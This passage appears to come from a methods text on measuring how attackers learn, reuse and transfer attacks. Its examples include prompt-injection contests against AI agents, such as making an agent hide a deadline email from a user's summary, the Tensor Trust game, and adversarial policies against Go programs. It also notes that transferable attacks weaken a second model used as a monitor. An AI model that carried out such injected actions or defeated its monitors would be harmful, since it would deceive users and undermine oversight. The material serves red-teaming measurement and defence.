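Averaging over many people can hide sudden learning. Imagine attackers who take 60 minutes per task until they notice a certain trick, and 10 minutes on every later task. Anyone who hasn't noticed it has a 30% chance of doing so during each task. The group's average time is 60 minutes on the first task, 45 on the second, about 35 on the third and 12 on the tenth. These averages lie exactly on an exponential curve that levels off at 10 minutes, which looks like gradual improvement, even though each attacker's time drops from 60 minutes to 10 in a single step.

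In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam found a similar pattern when they re-examined the records of individual animals in conditioning experiments. Most of the animals had changed their behaviour abruptly, but at different times and by different amounts, so the group averages rose smoothly. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning research in neuroscience, traces complaints about group averages back to the 1930s and concludes that these averages obscure how quickly many animals go from novice to expert.

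*One Giant Leap for Categorizers* is closer to an attacker's situation because it concerns people and animals who have to discover a rule. Someone may find the rule all at once, and different people find it at different times, so the average at any stage includes both those who have found it and those who haven't. The psychologist William Estes warned decades earlier that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same average.

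Plotting each attacker separately avoids the problem, though the plots will be noisy. An analyst can also align everyone's records at the point where their times drop and average around it. This needs care because a few lucky tasks in a row look just like a sudden insight.

Differences in skill cause a second error, because the pooled hazard falls as the best attackers succeed and drop out. If half of a group succeeds at a rate of 1.0 per hour and half at 0.1, the pooled hazard falls from 0.55 to about 0.23 per hour after two hours, even though nobody's ability has changed.

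The same effect can hide real improvement. If every attacker in that group steadily doubles her rate over the two hours, the pooled hazard still falls, from 0.55 to about 0.31. The pooled hazard can therefore fall whether individual attackers get worse, stay the same or double their rate.

### Student attackers at Chalmers

In the 1990s Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson of Chalmers University in Sweden invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system, in which several connected machines work together, to find out what attackers do over time. In *Security intrusion process* (1997), they describe the experiment as realistic and report that they recorded the students' activities continuously. Researchers can use such a record to measure the times between successive breaches by the same attackers, which they can't do with a list of final results.

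*An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996) first presented a three-phase hypothesis drawn from this and similar experiments. In the learning phase, attackers are still getting to know the system and rarely break in. If they do, it is more by luck than by skill. In the standard attack phase, they apply known methods and are considerably more likely to succeed. Once those methods run out, attackers enter the innovative phase, where they have to invent their own and the chance of success falls again.

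A cumulative count of one attacker's breaches would form an S-shaped curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. A flat stretch can therefore mean that the attacker knows too little or that she has already used everything she knows. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, likewise expect the success rate to be low in both flat phases, "for different reasons".

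Breaches in the standard phase were statistically equivalent, and the times between them seemed to follow an exponential distribution. If so, the hazard is constant. If the average gap is four hours, the chance of going another four hours without a breach is 37%, whether the last breach was five minutes ago or yesterday.

Littlewood and colleagues had guessed that the hazard might be constant and asked for experiments. The Chalmers data support this guess for the middle phase, and Jonsson and Olovsson conclude that engineers could apply ordinary reliability methods, developed for component failures, to security breaches.

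A constant hazard also suggests that any improvement in the students came before the standard phase, because improvement during it would have shortened the gaps between breaches. But the students may have kept getting better while the remaining weaknesses got harder to find, two effects that Littlewood and colleagues expected to cancel out. Gaps between breaches of one system can't show which explanation is right, because each breach uses up a weakness. Testing the same students on a new system could have helped to separate the two explanations.

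There are good reasons to be cautious about the three phases. The attackers were undergraduates at one university, and a professional who already knows the standard methods might finish the learning phase in an afternoon or skip it. Jonsson and Olovsson derived the hypothesis from the same experiments that support it, so it still needed a test on new attackers. Also, if an analyst uses the breach rate to decide where one phase ends, the phases will differ in breach rate by definition. A stricter test would define the phases by what attackers are doing, such as reading documentation or running known tools, and then compare the breach rates.

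In a small sample, passing a statistical test for the exponential distribution is also weak evidence for it, because data from many other distributions would pass too. Pooling attackers of unequal skill should produce more very short and very long gaps than an exponential distribution predicts, so a good fit would suggest that the students were fairly similar in skill. That is plausible for classmates but much less so for entrants to a public contest.

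Later researchers adopted the phases without much further testing. In *Modeling system integrity of a security critical system using Colored Petri Nets*, Houmb and Sallhammar (2005) built a simulation in which tokens representing threats move between states after random delays. They suggested using the learning phase for the delay before an attack starts and the standard phase for the delay before it succeeds. The innovative phase has no delay of its own in the model. The paper applies the Chalmers results sensibly, but it includes no new data on attackers, so it adds no support for those results.

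### The honeymoon effect

If attackers need time to learn a system, new software should be safest just after release. Software engineers would expect the opposite, because user reports of ordinary bugs peak right after release. Reports then fall because the easy bugs turn up first and developers fix them.

Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, tested this on security flaws. They collected release dates for 700 versions of 38 popular software packages, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server, and matched them with more than 30,000 exploitable flaws that became public between January 1999 and January 2008. They said a release had a honeymoon if more time passed between its release and the first publicly reported flaw than between the first flaw and the second.

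Of the 700 releases, 431 (62%) had a honeymoon, meaning that the first flaw took longer to find than the second. The median time to the first flaw was 110 days, and the range was from one day to over three years. The median ratio of the time before the first flaw to the time between the first and second was 1.54 overall and 1.8 for major releases.

The honeymoon is probably real, but it is modest. If flaws appeared at a constant rate, the first interval would be the longer one in half of all releases by chance, so the baseline for these numbers is 50%. The share also varied by release year, from 71% for 2002 to 49% for 2004. The median ratio for all software (1.54) is hard to reconcile with the medians that Clark and colleagues give for open-source software (1.23) and closed-source software (1.48), because it is higher than both.

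The study's best evidence that familiarity matters comes from the code that developers carry over from one version to the next. This is often much of the program, so attackers already know parts of a new release. In 77% of cases, the first flaw reported in a release also affected earlier versions. Such flaws can't have been very easy to find, since they had survived at least one earlier release. When the first flaw was in new code instead, the honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high, so new code gave more protection than code attackers had had years to study.

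A release gets a honeymoon only if attackers need a new attack. About a fifth of the inherited flaws were already public when the new version came out, so an existing attack worked on the first day. When Clark and colleagues include these flaws, the median honeymoon drops to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, which means no honeymoon in the typical case.

There are other possible explanations besides familiarity. Clark and colleagues suggest that the first flaw might help people find a similar one, that the tools built to find it might make the next search easier, or that news of it might attract other attackers. They left these possibilities for later work. The last one involves no learning, since more people searching will find flaws faster even if nobody's skill changes. New software also tends to have few users, so attackers have less reason to attack it.

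The 110 days are calendar time until a public report, with no record of how many people were looking or for how many hours. The data pool successes from the whole world, so they can't show whether any individual attacker improved. Clark and colleagues cite the Chalmers students as evidence that attackers find bugs quickly once they have spent the time to learn a system. The two studies fit together well, but neither can confirm the other, because the Chalmers work covers few systems and the software data contain no observations of attackers.

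### A competition with 271,588 attempts

A recent contest recorded far more attacks than either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan AI, a company with an online arena for attacking AI models. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker never talks to the model but plants the injection in material that the model reads.

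Gray Swan designed 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. In 18 of them the AI agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or managing a home, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. Each scenario specified the user's harmless request, the place where the attacker could insert text, and the harmful action the attacker had to cause. In one, a user asked the agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controlled the text of a marketing email and had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

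The attack also had to stay hidden. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One of these was always concealment. An attack passed if it scored above 7 on every criterion. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model. Dziemian and colleagues took the threshold of 7 from earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data.

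The contest lasted three weeks and had $40,000 in prizes. After a trial wave with four scenarios, which the results leave out, two main waves offered the other 37. Participants could attack any of 13 models, each under a false name that differed for each participant. The website started each person on an effectively random model. These measures matter for fairness because several of the paper's authors work for companies whose models were in the contest. Participants could then switch models and scenarios as they liked.

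| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Participants | 464 |
| Attempts | 271,588 |
| Attempts that participants submitted for judging | 67,634 |
| Successful attacks | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.2 |

Participants saw the agent's reply to each attempt before deciding whether to submit it, so successes that nobody submitted aren't counted. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates against the same model and scenario but kept the same text if it was used against a different model.

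Attackers succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the success rate showed no clear relation to the number of attackers, so differences in that number probably don't explain the ranking.

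The rates are higher than real attackers should expect. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action to aim for. The organisers had also asked for extra filters around the models to be switched off. But the agent answered only once, so participants could not build up an attack over several turns.

### Straight lines and steep stretches

Dziemian and colleagues plotted the running total of successes against attempts for each model. The lines are roughly straight, which means attackers succeeded about as often per attempt at the end as at the beginning. Models that were harder to break early on mostly stayed that way.

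A straight line counts against the idea that attackers were running out of weaknesses and, at first sight, against learning too. If the number of attempts needed for each new success had followed the power law with *b* = 0.3, and nothing else had changed, the line would have bent upward, and the second half of the attempts would have produced about 63% of the successes instead of 50%. A bend of that size should be visible in a plot of thousands of attempts.

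But the scenarios people attacked did change. People chose their own targets, and most probably began with an easy one. Suppose a beginner succeeds in 3% of attempts at easy scenarios and 1.5% at hard ones. If participants move from easy to hard scenarios while their skill doubles, their success rate stays at 3% and the line is straight. Harder scenarios may also have arrived partway through, since the scenarios came in waves. The published lines combine all of a model's scenarios, so they don't show such shifts.

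The 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. They averaged close to 4,800 attempts each, while the other 414 averaged about 80. The lines therefore mostly describe what those 50 people did, so newcomers can't have hidden much improvement among the regulars by keeping the average down.

Those few dozen people provide a rough test of whether practice helps. The 50 people with the most attempts made about 88% of all attempts, and they had at most about 88% of the successes, since that was the share of the 50 most successful people. Someone who had made thousands of attempts was therefore not clearly more likely to succeed on the next one than someone who had made a few dozen, as we would expect if practice strongly improved the odds. However, the shares are approximate, and small changes in them would give the most active people a moderately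 higher success rate. Those people may also have spent more of their time on the hardest models.

Reuse distorts the lines in the opposite direction, making them steeper. Several lines have steeper stretches, including those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL 235B between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think someone may have found an effective strategy at that point and then used it repeatedly. They link sharp rises for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 to templates that worked in many places with only small changes. In the sample they examined, the most widely used template produced 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, all by one person.

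That person got 63 successes from one very good idea. The pooled count gives each of them equal weight, just as the Mechanical Turk campaign counted every use of a fill-in-the-blank template. There were 8,648 successes across about 450 combinations of model and scenario, an average of about 19 per combination, so most successes must have been against combinations that had already been broken.

Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5. A participant who broke a hard model first could therefore break several easier ones quickly by reusing the attack, without having become any better at finding attacks. A participant who started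 with an easy model would have had to search almost from scratch for an attack on a hard one.

Luck was also a large factor. A replayed attack often failed even against the model it had originally worked on. An attacker who changes a few words after a failure and then succeeds may credit the new words, even if the old ones would have worked on a second try. This makes it harder for attackers to learn from their results and for analysts to tell whether they have learned.

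Learning which broad strategy to favour would have raised an attacker's success rate by about a third at most. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 broad strategies, with about four per attempt. Attempts using the best strategy succeeded 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts, and most strategies fell between 3% and 4%. The specific wording seems to matter much more, which fits attackers making occasional lucky discoveries rather than improving gradually. But the strategies often occur together, and people who persistently use a single one can skew its rate, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

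The plots also show success by attempt rather than by hour. If a participant learns to write an attack in two minutes instead of ten but still succeeds in 3% of attempts, she works five times as fast, yet the plots don't show her progress. This gain in speed would be the most important kind of improvement for an organiser who pays by the hour.

The competition's records should allow a better test than its published curves. An analyst could take each participant's scenarios in the order they were tried and count the attempts before the first success in each, treating abandoned scenarios as censored. The analyst would count successes that reuse an earlier template separately, and would control for difficulty by comparing people who tried the same scenario early in their own sequence with people who tried it late. The 50 regulars made thousands of attempts each, which is probably enough data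 for this. Gray Swan has shared the full dataset with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so either could do the analysis.

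## How attacks are reused by their finders and by others

People can reuse a working attack in four ways. Suppose a customer finds a way of asking that makes a supermarket's recipe assistant write a poem about football. If she uses it on the same assistant the next day to get another football poem, she is repeating the attack. If she uses it to get tax advice from the assistant, she is extending the attack to a new request, which is easy with a universal jailbreak. If she tries it on a bank's chatbot, she is transferring it to another system. If she posts it online and a stranger uses it, the stranger is copying it.

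Copying can be combined with any of the other kinds of reuse, since the stranger may want a football poem, tax advice or something from the bank. A useful record of reuse therefore includes who found the attack and which system and request it was for. Each kind of reuse can fail for a different reason. The supermarket may have fixed the assistant overnight, the phrasing may work only for poems, or the bank's chatbot may not have the same weakness. The stranger may not know how to continue if the assistant answers differently than it did in the post.

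### What a reused attack saves

The share of time that an attacker saves by already having an attack is

*savings = 1 − (time to reuse / time to discover)*.

If an attack takes 7 hours to discover and 5 minutes to reuse, reusing it saves 1 − 5/420, or about 99%, of the discovery time. Reuse saves no time if it takes as long as discovery did, and it loses time if adapting the old attack takes longer than finding a new one would have.

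Reuse also spreads the cost of discovery over many requests. If *D* is the time to discover the attack and *u* is the time per use, the average time per request over *n* requests is

*C(n) = D/n + u*.

| Number of requests | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per request | 425 | 47 | 9.2 | 5.4 |

Spread over 100 requests, the 7 hours of discovery add only 4.2 minutes to each. If the owner strengthens the system so that discovery takes 14 hours, an attacker with a single request needs almost twice as long, while an attacker with 100 requests needs 13.4 minutes for each instead of 9.2. The time to a first success is therefore a poor guide to how much a safeguard slows down an attacker who wants many forbidden answers.

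By the same formula, if an attacker could find a separate, narrow attack for each request in an hour, a universal jailbreak that took 7 hours to find would save time overall from the eighth request on. If the universal jailbreak worked only half the time, each request would take two tries on average, which would raise the time per request over 100 requests from 9.2 to 14.2 minutes.

Time savings are harder to define for copied attacks, because the discoverer and the copier are different people. If an expert finds an attack in two hours and a novice copies it in ten minutes, the savings are 92% of the expert's time. If the novice would have needed 40 hours to find it alone, the savings are over 99%, and if the novice would never have found it, there is no discovery time to compare with. Anyone who reports savings should state whose discovery time they used and separate reuse from discovery.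 For example, the UK AI Security Institute once needed only 10 minutes against a model, but it was using an attack that was already known.

### A game that showed players the attacks against them

Records of attacks rarely show who copied from whom. The online game Tensor Trust is an exception because players could read every attack that others made on them.

Each player owns a virtual bank account guarded by a language model. The player writes the model's instructions and chooses an access code that should open the account. An attacker picks another account, usually from a list of about ten with similar balances, and submits text, which the game inserts between the defender's instructions. If the model replies with exactly "access granted", the attacker takes 5% or 10% of the balance. Otherwise the defender earns a small reward.

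Every account has an attack history that lists the full text of each attack, the model's reply, whether the attack succeeded and how much money the attacker took. The designers wanted players to use the history to repair their defences, but also expected them to reuse successful attacks. Players can read one another's attacks in the history but not on the game's front page, which lists only names and amounts.

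Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those succeeded. The rest were tests that players ran on their own defences or in a practice area.

If a player receives a text and later uses it, that alone doesn't show copying, because popular texts were circulating anyway and active players both receive and send more texts. Chen and colleagues therefore matched each received text with up to five others sent in the previous 24 hours to players who had similar balances and used the same language model. The player had never received the matched texts and didn't receive them in the following two weeks. This is a good comparison because it compares received and unreceived texts for the same player at the same time.

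A text counted as reused if the player sent it to somebody else within seven days, even if the capitalization or spacing differed. The count excluded texts of fewer than 40 characters, texts containing the player's own access code and texts the player had already used.

| What happened when the text arrived | Number of texts | Reused within a week |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded | 13,839 | 10.0% |
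| It failed, but the model leaked the access code | 7,164 | 7.4% |
| Near-miss: the reply began with "access granted" but continued | 9,621 | 1.0% |
| It failed in any other way | 215,205 | 0.72% |
| It never arrived (matched texts) | 1,220,305 | 0.03% |

Players were roughly 300 times as likely to use a text that had beaten them as a matched text that had never reached them. When they reused a successful attack within two weeks, they did so within a day 81% of the time. These are calendar times, and the records don't show how many minutes of work each reuse took.

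### What players chose to copy

Reuse of near-misses shows whether players copied attacks that looked successful or attacks the game scored as successes. A research assistant who didn't know the study's questions read a sample of near-miss replies and judged that 69% granted access and another 29% partly did. But the game scored all near-misses as failures, and players reused them about as rarely as ordinary failures. With the text, the defence and the sender held constant, Chen and colleagues estimate a difference in reuse of −0.5 percentage points between near-misses and ordinary failures, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 0.7. In the same comparison, reuse was 7.3 points higher for successful texts than for failed ones.

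Players often had a better text to copy than the near-miss, because after 58% of near-misses the same attacker broke into the account within an hour, nearly always with a different text. In those cases, players reused the later, successful text 18% of the time and the near-miss 1.4% of the time. Similarly, players reused a text that leaked an access code 9.5% of the time when the attacker used the code and took the money within an hour, compared with 3.0% when no theft followed.

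Players also edited the texts they received instead of copying them exactly. Chen and colleagues grouped texts into families of near-copies and checked whether players later used a different text from the same family. Compared with failures, successes raised this kind of use by 2.6 points and near-misses raised it by 2.2. Players therefore seem to have found ideas worth developing in near-misses, even though the texts themselves weren't worth copying. An organiser who searches the logs only for identical texts would miss this reuse.

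The evidence that players copied the texts they received is much stronger for successful attacks than for failed ones. In the raw figures, players used even failed texts they had received more than 20 times as often as matched texts. But when Chen and colleagues compared how often players used the same text when they had and hadn't received it, and adjusted for the text's popularity, the difference was slightly negative for failed texts and 8.8 points for successful ones.

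Players could also have learned an attack by talking to the attacker outside the game. If so, they should have used the attacker's other texts more often than the matched texts. They did not, which counts against this explanation, although an attacker could still have shared one particular text.

### How much successful attacking used received texts

Chen and colleagues also worked backward from about 300,000 attacks to find out whether the attacker had received the text before using it.

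| Origin of the text | Share of attacks | Share of successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker had received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| The attacker had received a near-copy | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| The attacker was the first in the game to use it | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Others had used it, but the attacker had not received it | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Fewer than one attack in ten used a text that the attacker had previously received, but these attacks produced almost a quarter of the successes. Attackers needed about 6 attempts per success with a received text, 75% fewer than the 24 or so they needed with a new one.

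That figure is a rough estimate. A player who invented a text and then sent it to fifty accounts counts as its first user all fifty times, so the row for new texts includes both discoveries and players reusing their own texts. Attackers also chose which texts to copy and whom to attack with them. The table shows only the order of events, so some players who received a text before using it may have learned it elsewhere.

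Attacks spread from player to player. In 18% of the cases where a player received a text before first using it, the sender had also received it from someone else, and the longest chain ran through seven successive targets. In a third of the cases where players reused a text within a week, their targets included the player who had sent it.

### Repeating an attack after a repair

An attack history helps defenders as well as people who copy attacks. Chen and colleagues followed 12,531 breaches, counting only the first successful attack on each player from each group of near-identical attacks. Many accounts were barely in use, and the owner came back within a week after only 27% of breaches, which are the ones the table covers.

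| What the returning owner did | Within an hour | Within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Put a changed defence into use | 32% | 78% |
| Tested the attack or a near-copy on their own defence | 20% | 42% |
| Used the attack or a near-copy against others | 15% | 45% |

The same text succeeded in 86% of repeat attacks before the defence changed and in 36% afterward. The two figures come from different breaches, and attackers chose whom to attack again, so the drop could partly reflect their choices. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each changed defence with other players' defences over the same periods. The success rate of near-copies of the attack fell 24.5 percentage points more against the changed defence than against the others (95% confidence interval 13 to 36 points). Only 203 breaches had enough repeat attacks for this comparison, and they mostly involved heavily used attacks and very active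 players.

The repairs made the old attacks less effective, but at a success rate of 36%, a text was still far more likely to work than the average attack in the game. With 5 minutes per try, a drop from 86% to 36% would raise the average time per success from about 6 minutes to about 14, still far less than 7 hours of searching. This assumes that every changed defence had the same chance of holding. The repairs may instead have stopped the attack completely on some accounts and done nothing on others, in which case trying again on a repaired account would waste time.

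A repair protects only the account whose owner makes it. Other accounts are still open to the copied attack, so Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether defenders could work from a description of the technique instead of the attack's full text.

### Who reused the attacks

Few defenders became attackers through the attack history. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, 77 had received an attack before making their first one, and six of those reused a text they had received.

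Nearly all the copying came from people who were already attacking. Among players who had attacked nobody in the previous week, reuse was 0.4 percentage points higher after receiving a successful attack than after receiving a failed one. Among those who had made at least 50 attacks that week, the difference was 17.4 points. Receiving a successful attack had no measurable effect on whether a player attacked anyone in the next week, but it influenced which text they used. Experience from earlier weeks made little further difference once recent activity was taken into account.

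This affects how far the results apply elsewhere. Nearly everyone in a red-teaming competition is attacking, so copying could be much more common there than in Tensor Trust, where no attack on another player followed within a week in 61% of cases. Most companies' customers, however, have no reason to attack anybody.

Tensor Trust is a game played for virtual money, and its players used three language models from 2023 to guard their accounts. The game allowed and rewarded attacks, and a fixed phrase determined whether an attack had succeeded. Attacks were not randomly assigned to players, so some unmeasured difference could explain part of the gap in reuse between received and matched texts. The records also show which attacks reached an account but not whether its owner read them. However, the excess reuse was concentrated among players who had been active in the hour before the attack arrived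 and were therefore likely to notice it.

One person with two accounts could look like two people copying from each other. When Chen and colleagues dropped every text that its receiver reused within ten minutes, the difference between successful and matched texts fell only from 8.8 to 7.5 points. Dropping all pairs of players who had attacked each other at least five times reduced it to 5.4 points. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, but people with two accounts probably don't explain all of it.

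### A weakness that a machine found and a person used

In Tensor Trust, people both found and copied the attacks, and copying took no skill beyond pasting text. In research on the board game Go, by contrast, finding an attack took a large amount of computing, and people needed skill to reuse it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and plays far better than any person. The attacking program trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It had access to the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but not to the network's weights.

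Finding the first weakness took 20.4 days on a V100, a chip for training neural networks, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a simple rule that blocked the attack completely. When they trained the attacker again, it found a second weakness, in how KataGo evaluates large ring-shaped groups of stones. This took 2,223 V100-days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though it loses to human amateurs.

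People had been using KataGo since 2019, including many professionals who played against it for practice. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. This suggests that ordinary use was a very slow way to find the problem, but it doesn't count as failed red-teaming because most of those people were trying to improve their Go, not break the program.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned the attack by studying records of the attacker's games, then used it without any help from a program. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a program unconnected to the authors and the strongest then available on the KGS Go server. He also won after giving it a head start of nine stones, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people later reproduced the attack against KataGo and four other programs.

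Pelrine's version of the attack also worked better against other Go programs than the attacking program's did. The program won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It plans its moves as if its opponent were KataGo, so it often mispredicts what other programs will play. Pelrine had learned the idea behind the attack and could adjust, and he beat Leela Zero too.

The effort he saved can't sensibly be calculated, because the discovery took chip-days and the reuse took a person's time, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many hours he spent studying the games. The program's own reuse can be compared with the discovery, since both are measured in chip-days. KataGo's developer had begun training it on ring-shaped positions, and the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. After another 1,155 chip-days of training, the attacker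 won 47% of its games against that version with more search. That was 48% fewer chip-days than the original discovery took, but the figure is misleading without the much lower success rate.

### Attacks that were harder to reproduce

A person who can reproduce one attack found by a machine can't necessarily reproduce every other. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against better-defended versions of KataGo and against a Go program they had built on a different kind of neural network. Pelrine again studied the game records and tried to win without help.

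A Go program is stronger when it searches more, because it examines more positions before each move. Researchers measure search in "visits". The KataGo version in the first four rows is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Attack | Target | Visits per move | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gift" | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | Succeeded |
| "Gift" | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 and 512 | Failed in several attempts |
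| "Continuous" | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Succeeded after more than 20 attempts |
| "Big" | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Succeeded on the third attempt |
| Ring-shaped group | The program with the different network | 65,536 | Succeeded; the easiest of the four |

An attack that works reliably for a machine can be almost unusable for a person. The program that discovered the gift attack won 91% of its games with it at 512 visits, but Pelrine couldn't win at all at that setting. Tseng and colleagues think the attack works only if KataGo searches one part of the board enough to make the mistake but not enough to notice it. A program can probably control that balance much more precisely than a person. The big attack has a simpler aim, which is to build a larger ring.

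If Pelrine tried the attacks in the order the paper describes them, he had already made more than 20 attempts at the continuous attack before he started on the big one, and that practice could explain part of the difference between 20 attempts and three. Tseng and colleagues don't say how many hours he spent on any of the attacks.

Pelrine's 14 wins showed that a human expert could use the weakness, not only a program with access to KataGo's network. The exact 95% confidence interval for his success rate runs from 68% to nearly 100%, and even the lower end is remarkable against an opponent that top professionals normally can't beat. But the interval accounts only for luck in his own games, not for differences between people, because he was the only person measured.

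He is also an unusual case, because he is a Go expert who worked with the team that trained the attackers. A typical club player might need much longer or never manage it. Other people later succeeded with the original attack, so it doesn't depend on his particular talent, but nobody recorded how many people tried and failed. His failures with the gift attack are censored attempts. He didn't succeed in a handful of games at 256 and 512 visits, which is weak evidence that no person could.

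### Transfer between language models

There is much more evidence about transfer for language models, because anyone can replay a text against another model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition that Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025, a year before the indirect prompt injection contest. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts against AI agents based on 22 models.

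The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules for the agent to follow and a violation for the attacker to cause. In one, the agent acted as a medical clerk, and the attacker had to get another patient's records. Some scenarios called for direct attacks in conversation and others for indirect prompt injections. Programs and language models judged the results, and participants could appeal, ultimately to a person at the UK AI Security Institute. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model in every scenario.

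The researchers then filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in all. To measure transfer, they took attacks that had worked on one model and replayed them on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models also worked well on weaker ones, and the weaker models were vulnerable to attacks taken from almost any other model. Models from the same company tended to have the same weaknesses. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, puts the share of attacks that transfer between models at 15% to 50%.

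Some attacks also extended to new requests with almost no work. An attacker can reuse one template in seconds by filling in a new harmful task, though the attempt will often fail. The template caused violations in 58% of all scenarios tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

An attacker with a collection of such attacks can skip most of the search for ones that work on a new model. When the researchers tried one attack from the collection per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most of the models did so in nearly every scenario. These models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which no participant had attacked in the competition.

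The replays could underestimate or overestimate what a person would achieve. The researchers sent each attack unchanged, while a person could adapt it after a refusal. But for attacks that took several messages, they kept the earlier part of the conversation, including the original model's replies, and asked the new model only for what came next. The original model might already have started to cooperate by then, and a person starting from the beginning with the new model might never get that far. The collection also contains only attacks that had worked and passed a strict judge, so an average attempt would transfer less often.

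Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants in their 2026 competition could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, so some attacks may transfer well because the people who wrote them had already worked on several models.

An attack that works on one version of a program may not work on another version. In the Go experiments by Tseng and colleagues, one attacker trained against the team's hardened version of KataGo also beat the December 2023 version in 66% of games at 256 visits, but another attacker trained against the same hardened version won only 4%. The gift attack won no games against two other programs, even when those programs did almost no search.

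### Why the times on two systems depend on each other

If attacks transfer, an attacker's time on one system depends on what they have already broken. Let *D* be the average time to find an attack on the second system from scratch, *r* the time to try the old attack there, and *q* the probability that the old attack works. The average time to a first success on the second system is then

*r + (1 − q) × D*.

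If discovery takes 4 hours on average and a try takes 5 minutes, the average time is about 3.5 hours when *q* is 15% and about 2.1 hours when *q* is 50%, the two ends of Zou's range.

The order in which someone attacks systems also matters, because attacks transfer more easily from hard systems to easy ones than the other way round. Suppose one chatbot takes 10 hours to break from scratch, another takes 2 hours, and trying an old attack takes 5 minutes. Suppose also that an attack on the harder chatbot works on the easier one 80% of the time, while an attack on the easier one works on the harder one only 5% of the time.

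| Who attacks what | Average minutes on the hard chatbot | Average minutes on the easy chatbot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people attack each | 600 | 120 | 5 |
| The same people attack the hard one first | 600 | 29 | 21 |
| The same people attack the easy one first | 575 | 120 | 4.8 |

The hard chatbot looks either 5 or 21 times as hard as the easy one, although neither chatbot has changed. This problem came up in the 2025 competition, where OpenAI's o3 joined late, after participants had had time to build up working attacks. The researchers warn that this may have inflated the success rate against o3.

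Using different people removes this dependence only if they don't share what they find. Suppose ten testers attack the same chatbot, and each tester's time to succeed is exponentially distributed with an average of 10 hours. If they work separately, half of them succeed within 6.9 hours. The fastest of the ten takes one hour on average, so if that person posts the attack in the team's chat and everyone else copies it at once, all ten finish then. Fitting a survival curve to these times as ten independent successes would give a narrow confidence interval, even though all ten times depend on how quickly one person happened to succeed.

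Transfer also undermines a common reason for using two systems. A company might have a second model check the first one's actions, expecting that an attacker with a 10% chance of breaking each model in a day has only a 1% chance of breaking both. If half of the attacks that work on the first model also work on the second, the chance is at least 5%.

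## Comparing experts, novices and automated attackers

An organiser can plot one survival curve for each group on the same axes to see whether experts break a system sooner than novices, or a program sooner than people. A lower curve at a given time means that a larger share of that group has broken the system by then. A gap between small groups may be due to chance, so analysts also test for that and estimate the size of the gap.

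### The log-rank test and the hazard ratio

The log-rank test is the standard way to compare two survival curves, such as those for five experts and five novices who each have eight hours to attack a chatbot. Each time someone succeeds, the analyst counts how many people in each group were still trying and calculates each group's expected share of that success if skill made no difference.

| Hours | Who succeeds | Experts still trying just before | Novices still trying just before | Expected successes for experts |
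|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An expert | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | An expert | 4 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 3 | An expert | 3 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 4 | A novice | 2 | 5 | 0.29 |
| 6 | An expert | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 7 | A novice | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |

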